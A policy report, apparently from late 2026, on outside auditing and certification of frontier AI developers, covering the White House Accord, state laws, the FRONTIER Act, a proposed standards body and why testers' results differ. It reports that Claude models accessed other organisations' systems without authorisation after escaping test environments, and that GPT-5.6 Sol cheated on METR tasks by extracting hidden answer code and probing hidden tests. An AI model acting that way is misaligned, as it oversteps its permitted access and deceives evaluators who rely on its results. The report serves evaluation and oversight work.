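# Comparable AI safety standards, accountable certifiers, and routes from restricted to wider access

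## Who checks AI developers, and what a certificate claims

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. So far, these companies have done most of the checking themselves. They choose which dangers to test for, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, run the tests, and summarise the results in a "system card" published with the model. Outsiders have taken part, mostly by invitation and on the company's terms. System cards often give little detail on the methods behind the results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

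Events in 2026 made that arrangement harder to defend. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. Several states wrote outside checking into law, members of Congress drafted a national version, and in September six companies promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Charities, start-ups, consultancies, accounting practices and government bodies would do this work, and their jobs differ considerably. Here, "certifier" covers all of them and means any outside body that others rely on to judge whether a developer or a model meets a standard.

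### Five activities under one name

A standard is a written account of what counts as good enough, or of how to do a job properly. The best-known American standard for AI is the Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by NIST, the federal government's measurement agency. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it as entirely voluntary and as the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. "Only" is a little strong, since an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers similar ground. Testers also have a standard for their own work, AEF-1, which lists the minimum conditions under which an outsider should test a model, along with questions about conflicts of interest. Several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

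An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures models' abilities in biology, ran one on OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. The result concerns one model under one set of conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure such results mean much outside the settings of the test.

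An auditor checks a developer's controls, records and claims against stated criteria, and could in principle do so without testing any of its models. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of whether frontier developers comply with the state's safeguards. NPR reported this autumn that no law requires developers to accept third-party evaluations, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. That is consistent with the Illinois law, which had already been enacted, because the law requires audits of compliance rather than tests of models.

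A certificate is a formal statement that something meets a standard, without the pages of reservations an audit report can contain. The nearest example in frontier AI is probably from January 2025, when Anthropic announced that Schellman, an American assessment firm, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, assignment of responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. Schellman therefore attested that Anthropic runs such a system. The certificate is not evidence either way on whether a particular Claude model could help someone make a weapon.

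Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that a certifier is competent and impartial. Anthropic's certificate from Schellman has some authority because the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which oversees certifiers in many industries, had accredited Schellman for that standard. Testers who look for catastrophic risks in frontier models have no equivalent accreditation yet, though several of the laws below are attempts to create it.

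Frontier AI has a fair number of evaluations, some early auditing, and almost no certification. No frontier model is certified as safe to release, and no accredited body is ready to issue such a certificate. The closest available offering covers products built on top of the models. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and a company called AIUC now offer a joint package of SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a firm's security and related controls, and AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, describes the package as a promising step because it adds technical tests of the agents and repeats them every quarter.

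### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent promise of outside checking, and also the vaguest. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The title reflects an executive order of the same day, which directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

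It consists mainly of four layers of oversight, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. First, each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that any failures get fixed. Third, the company engages "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people in the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

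None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and sets up no government certification process. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. As of early December, the commitments were still voluntary.

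For auditing, the accord's gaps matter more than its legal status. It does not define an independent auditor, and it sets no qualifications, testing method, reporting requirements or duty to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

Desai concludes that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, so she has a commercial reason to want stricter rules about who may do this work, but her point holds regardless. Suppose one developer hires a consultancy that helped design its monitoring software. The contract covers only that software, allows a week, supplies logs that the developer has selected, and keeps the report confidential. The consultancy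 confirms that the alarms go off when they should. A second developer brings in a team that has no other business with it, gives the team six months, and lets it stage attacks to see whether the monitoring catches them. The scope includes models that only the developer's own staff use, and the findings are published online. Both companies can tell their customers that an outside evaluator assessed whether their controls were "operating as intended".

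That last phrase refers to the developer's own intentions, so a weak control would pass if it worked exactly as its designers planned. Whether the plan was good enough is a separate question, and the answer depends on what an auditor measures the company against.

The time and access that evaluators get already vary widely. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra but, by SecureBio's account, gave it four, although an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to AEF-1. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another non-profit tester, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In the same month as the accord, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. That is far more access than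 SecureBio had, but Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. Either arrangement could arguably count towards the accord's third layer.

### Laws and bills

The states have gone further than the White House, and most of what they have enacted still lies ahead of its first use.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the basis for several of the others. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. If a developer of such models has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it does not require an outside audit. Two California laws from 2026 deal with auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency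 to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI risks and safeguards. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers when Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The audits begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law from the same year, creates a pilot of independent verification. The CCIA, a technology trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto the law, but he signed it. Virginia's HB 797, also enacted in 2026, only directs a legislative commission to study the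 licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill. The Transparency Coalition, which has advised legislators on several of these measures, expects Virginia to consider such a bill in early 2027.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the bill's tiers of developers. Everyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework. A "very large" developer,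 for which those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would go further than the auditor by continuously assessing whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies would fall into the top tier.

In return, the bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act as the relevant state laws. The RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports.

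In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. He also suggested that the pieces of the wider AI package could reach the House floor as one bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers in the November election, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The bill would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without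 him.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival testing and auditing bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so H.R. 9925 in its present form has very little time left. Auditing has unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates favour it. But Trump remains president and has resisted new rules for the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain under divided government, which seems right. For now, the legal duties come only from state law.

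### Who would do the checking

The bodies with the longest record of testing frontier models are small non-profits and research groups. The most prominent, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, focuses on whether models deceive the people who use and supervise them. SecureBio covers biology, and Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems more generally. These organisations run on grants that are tiny compared with what developers spend. METR's largest publicly announced award in its early years was about $17 million, from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund, in 2024. That is less than a fifth of one per cent of the $10 billion in development spending that would make a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

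METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that early access to unreleased models and free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

Commercial testers have more money than the non-profits. Irregular, a security company that tests how well models can hack, announced $80 million in investment in September 2025. Consultancies and assessment firms are larger still. Accenture employs more than 700,000 people, though few have tested a frontier model. Firms like Schellman have long experience examining controls and evidence and documenting their own independence, but they mostly lack the non-profits' knowledge of how models behave under attack. Desai concedes this, and writes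 that neither background automatically qualifies anyone to assess every part of an AI system. A serious check of a large developer would probably need both kinds of people. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let an IVO subcontract specialised work as long as it remained fully responsible for the result.

Governments test models too. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, several times what any of the non-profits had, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST. Some legislators want the state to do the decisive tests itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.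 A week earlier he and a Republican colleague had introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and another 30 if necessary, to examine a covered model before release. He was arguing for his own bill and offered no figures, at least in that account, but he has a point about clearances, because testers who may not see classified information about weapons are limited in how well they can judge whether a model adds to it.

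Others want to build up private auditing. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have had doubts about the supply of independent verifiers, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the state of that market and its independence from the AI industry.

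If the accord and the new laws are to rely on these bodies, a buyer or regulator needs to know whether a favourable finding about one developer means the same as a favourable finding about another, when different people assessed them with different methods and access. Somebody also has to be able to discover when a certifier was wrong, and the certifier has to face consequences for it. Developers now release some of their most capable models to a few approved users first, which raises the question of what evidence should be required, and who should judge it, before everyone else gets access.

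## What a developer is measured against

Under most of the new rules, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Two developers could therefore make very different promises and both receive clean audits, and someone who read both reports would learn very little about which developer was safer.

### Different thresholds for the same danger

A threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases the threshold at which each company's special safeguards began in the 2025 editions. The companies revise these documents often, so the table can show how thresholds differ but not which company is strictest today.

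| Company and edition | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
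| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it (also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) | No formal threshold; the company undertook to keep studying the risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add to expected harm at a severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at a severe scale |

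The biological and chemical thresholds are fairly similar. A model that coached a chemistry graduate through an entire attack would probably cross all of them. But OpenAI's threshold covers making a weapon, while Anthropic's also covers using it, and those are separate problems. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s, but released it on the Tokyo subway by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas. A model that gave a novice reliable help with production and none with dispersal could be above OpenAI's threshold and below Anthropic's. A model that helped only with radiological weapons would be above Anthropic's and below OpenAI's.

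The baseline matters as much as the wording. OpenAI measured a model's help against what a novice could do with 2021 tools. An evaluator whose baseline was today's tools, including rival companies' models, would measure a smaller increase from the same model. If every developer used that baseline, each new model might add only a little to the last and none would cross the threshold, even as the total help available to a novice became large.

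Thresholds for cyberattacks are harder to compare. Suppose a model can use publicly known flaws to break into poorly defended organisations, such as small hospitals and town councils, without human help, but fails against any target with a competent security team. Thousands of these break-ins could add up to severe harm, which would put the model above Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI could reasonably have placed it below its own threshold because it can do neither of the things OpenAI gave as examples, although someone at the company might have argued that it still removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in that edition, so its auditor could not have checked the release against one.

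The same model can therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if testers agree about what it can do. Companies may also need different amounts of evidence before they act. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent that July. Both acted as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the biological threshold. A company with the same threshold that waited for proof could release a similar model with weaker safeguards and still be following its framework.

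### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check compliance, which is whether a developer followed its framework, or adequacy, which is whether following the framework keeps risk acceptably low.

The answers can conflict. Suppose Developer A's framework requires six weeks of outside testing before every release, while Developer B's requires it only to consider outside testing where practical. If A cuts its testing to five weeks to meet a launch date, its auditor has to report a deviation. If B considers outside testing and decides against it, it gets a clean report. Auditing compliance alone therefore rewards vague promises and gives the lawyers who draft frameworks a reason to write them.

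The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a compliance audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same revenue cutoff as in California. The auditor checks compliance with the law's whole section on frameworks, which includes duties to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company picks them. The law firm Akerman likewise describes the audit as a check on whether developers follow their stated protocols.

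The Illinois law uses the word "adequacy", but the developer reviews it. The framework must describe how the company considers the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. An auditor could confirm that a meeting took place and that the participants had the test results, but the duty does not require the auditor to agree with their decision.

A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some frameworks already let developers adjust their requirements. OpenAI's 2025 edition allowed this if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A company that used such a clause properly would still fully comply with its framework, even with weaker safeguards than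 it had the year before. An auditor comparing one year with the next would need to read both editions of the framework and both audit reports.

Compliance audits are worth having. Even the best framework is useless if staff ignore it under pressure to release a model, and without an audit, outsiders have little way of knowing whether they do. But treating a clean Illinois audit as a safety rating would be a mistake.

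The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would create both kinds of audit. "Large" developers would undergo the compliance audit, and "very large" ones would also undergo the IVO's assessment of adequacy. The IVO would report at least every six months on the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only the company's own staff use. It would also have to judge whether the company conformed to its framework, which makes sense because an adequate plan matters little if nobody carries it out.

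A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a tier, which leaves some odd gaps. A laboratory that spent $12 billion and took in $4 billion over three years would miss the top tier's $5 billion revenue threshold and avoid the adequacy assessment, even if its models were as capable as any other developer's. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in spending would need a federal compliance audit but fall well below the Illinois revenue threshold.

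Under the bill as introduced, only the biggest companies would be assessed on whether their safeguards are good enough. For other companies, how far a compliance audit checked adequacy would depend on the federal rules for what a framework must contain. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements. Demanding requirements could make the audit a partial check on adequacy, but the requirements could also just list the headings a framework must include.

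### Candidates for a shared yardstick

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage says there is no detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough" for the most capable AI systems. Food inspectors have something similar in the legal limits on contaminants. Interviewed by Rubio-Licht (2026) for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, lists measurement standards and a duty to fix what testers find among the things that would keep outside evaluation from becoming a "checkbox exercise".

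Several documents could supply part of a standard for frontier AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. If two developers reported under those headings, a reader could compare who was responsible for each risk and spot risks that a company had identified but never measured. That would be better than comparing system cards with different structures. But NIST wrote the framework for any AI system, including hiring tools and medical software. It also deliberately left each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and still accept very different levels of risk.

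ISO/IEC 42001 has a practical advantage over NIST's framework because accredited firms such as Schellman already certify companies against it. A certified company decides which of its activities the certificate covers, sets its own criteria for acceptable AI risk, and explains which of the standard's listed controls it has left out. A customer could usefully compare two developers' records of these decisions, since one certificate might cover the whole company and the other a single product. Neither certificate would be evidence of how dangerous a model is, because the standard covers only how the company is managed.

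Standards bodies that want to assess more than a developer's processes are not yet ready to do so. Eswatini's national standards authority opened an AI safety centre with a private partner in October and plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001. Any certification service there will depend on validated assessment methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. Much richer countries also lack these for frontier models.

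The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a shared standard for frontier developers. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must define risk tiers, explain which it would accept, and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

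A company with no cyber threshold would therefore have a visible gap to fill. The AI Office can also compare the companies' reports, which are far less redacted than the public versions. But each company still defines its own tiers, so two signatories in good standing could reach different results on the sarin example. Coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

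### Judging by the outcome

Legislators could instead set the result they want and leave the method open. The FRONTIER Act would do this for very large developers through the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill and the Illinois law define a catastrophe almost identically, as a single incident involving a frontier model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies, auditors and officials would then at least agree on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. But neither text includes a probability, and the Illinois definition covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk.

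The bill fills that gap with a comparison of costs and benefits. Mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The simplest way to read this is as a sum. Multiply the probability of each possible catastrophe by the loss it would cause, add up the results, and compare the total with the expected benefits:

expected benefits > (probability × loss), summed over the possible catastrophes

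Suppose two models each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The more popular model passes because it is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits, while the other serves a small market and fails because it is expected to bring only $4 billion, even though the two are equally dangerous. Two models that the same IVO judged "acceptable" could therefore carry different risks. A company could also improve its position by making a more useful model without making a safer one.

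The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe. Another IVO might put it at 1 in 100, which would make the expected loss $100 billion, and the popular model would fail too. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities with enough confidence to say which IVO was right. The bill would let IVOs use different methods, because each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and metrics. But the Under Secretary would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before granting the licence, and would set minimum requirements for assessments, which might make the IVOs' assessments more alike over time.

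Despite these problems, an outcome standard has one large advantage over the other measures: a developer cannot pass simply by keeping its own commitments. But companies need shared methods before their results can be usefully compared.

### An industry standards body

Someone would have to write those methods. California considered creating a public commission to do so, then cut it from SB 813. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules.

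Hassabis's essay started talks between Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that the companies were working on it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

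The Information, an American technology publication, reported more details nine days later, and 李 covered its report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The companies planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also specify what the companies must do to fulfil their existing voluntary promises, which could help directly with the problem of vague frameworks. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself.

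The plan had changed a good deal since July. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first sought federal oversight. 李 writes that a draft executive order failed because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies now intended to run the body without government supervision.

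That removes much of what gives FINRA its force. A broker expelled from FINRA generally loses the right to deal with the public, while an AI company that left SAFA would lose some goodwill. Companies that write their own minimum standard also have an obvious reason to set it at a level they already meet.

The organisers did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, although SAFA could bring them in later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA's rules would become a barrier to smaller competitors who had no part in writing them. Both the limited coverage and the possible barrier seem to be reasonable concerns. A standard that covered only its founders would leave out some of the most important comparisons. If the founders imposed it on everyone, it would need a referee they did not appoint.

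By early December there was no confirmed launch. The signatories of the White House Accord had agreed to meet about standards, but it is unclear whether those meetings will replace SAFA or feed into it. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He still calls for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he backed a set of principles that King Charles III launched with several AI companies, though their drafters did not intend them to shape regulation.

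In November, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" in which they agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Australia went further on 10 November and announced that it would put AI standards into law, with a new regulator and significant penalties. It has not yet published a draft or settled which companies and models the law would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). None of these announcements sets an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable biological risk.

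### Whether it is too early to fix a standard

There is a reasonable case for not drawing that line yet. Suppose regulators had set a cyber threshold in 2024 based on a particular set of hacking exercises. Developers would have trained their models on similar exercises, newer models would have solved most of them, and the score would have stopped distinguishing dangerous models from ordinary ones. The threshold might still have stayed in force, because laws take a long time to change and companies would have built their compliance departments around it.

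*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too soon may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report defends California's approach, which lets companies design their own risk practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to verify it. It says one of the main choices California still has to make is how detailed frameworks should be. The dilemma is real, although one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and both companies benefit from the flexibility it recommends.

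One solution is to agree on how to report thresholds before agreeing on the thresholds themselves. Each developer would keep its own thresholds but describe them in a common form. For biological weapons, it would give the exact wording of its threshold, the baseline, the evidence on whether the model crosses the threshold, how sure the company must be before it acts, and what safeguards follow. If these turned out to be the wrong entries, changing the form would be much easier than changing a legal limit on what companies may release. Regulators would also have a record of which thresholds had given useful warning, which they would need to write a good common threshold.

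The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act already require developers to provide machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, which is a start toward making those assessments comparable. But neither lists common fields, so two companies could publish summaries that cannot be compared.

Without settling any science, a regulator could describe a dozen imaginary models and require every developer to publish how its framework would classify each one and what safeguards would follow. Good candidates include the model that helps with production but not dispersal and the one that can only break into small hospitals. The answers would expose differences that are hard to see in the frameworks themselves. If a developer answered "it depends" for most of the models, that would suggest its framework leaves those classifications open.

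Reporting alone would not stop a company from filling in every field correctly, disclosing that its model gives novices substantial help with pathogens, and releasing it anyway. For harms that large, a rough common minimum is probably better than a precise one that comes too late, provided that someone has a duty to revise it. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum rules for frameworks at least once a year, which partly addresses the worry that they would lock in weak science. But the bill would make those rules compulsory within 180 days while leaving common reporting formats to the Under Secretary's discretion. Given how little anyone knows about where the thresholds should be, the formats should probably come first.

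## Getting comparable results from different testers

Even if every developer adopted the same threshold, testers would still have to determine whether a particular model crosses it. Two competent testers can examine the same model in good faith and reach different answers. Most of the reasons are mundane, but several can change the verdict.

### One test from start to finish

In this invented example, a regulator asks two testers, A and B, whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks with little human help. Each tester will give the model practice break-ins on isolated computers and count how many it completes. If it completes half or more, the regulator will treat it as dangerous. Real testers also face all of the choices below.

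Both testers need a copy of the model, and a developer may keep changing the model until shortly before release. If A starts early, it may examine a version that no customer will ever use. The copies may also differ in their safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking. METR (2026) received two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one, which apparently lacked some of the usual restrictions. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber tests are run with reduced safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities. A test with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could get from the product, while a test with safeguards off estimates what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. A regulator might want both estimates but should never compare one with the other.

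Even tests with the same name can use different tasks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun 14 published benchmarks on three models. For one benchmark, the rerun shared no examples with the original because the data rows had changed order and the software had picked different ones.

Results also depend on the harness, which is the set of tools, instructions, memory and computing budget that a tester gives the model. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was only a lower limit on the model's ability.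 If tester A had stopped at 10 million tokens and tester B at 100 million, they would have reported rather different abilities for the same model.

The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. Tester A might report the 10% average, while tester B counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. In a joint exercise by government institutes, described below, two models each had mixed results on about half the tasks in one hacking benchmark, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others, so the score for those tasks depends on the counting rule.

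Testers also have to score the results. A break-in that ends with finding a hidden password is easy to score, but a long record of an agent's actions often is not, and many testers now use another AI model as the judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic scorers to the same 2,160 attempts at benchmark tasks and found that the scorers were not interchangeable. None of them was better at judging whether an agent had followed its policy than a scorer that answered "compliant" every time.

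### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Models are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9%, at a lower cost, in the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

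The harness even changed how much other settings mattered. Depending on the reasoning effort allowed, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. Two testers using different harnesses would therefore disagree about how much reasoning effort matters.

Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually more relevant, since a capable attacker would not choose a setup that limits the model's memory.

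Comparing scores from the two different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW made the same mistake. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold improvement, but some of the apparent leap came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company enabled two of these settings, which let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history.

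### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted partial work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR had to decide what to do with those attempts, and METR published the results of three possible decisions:

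| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR trusts |

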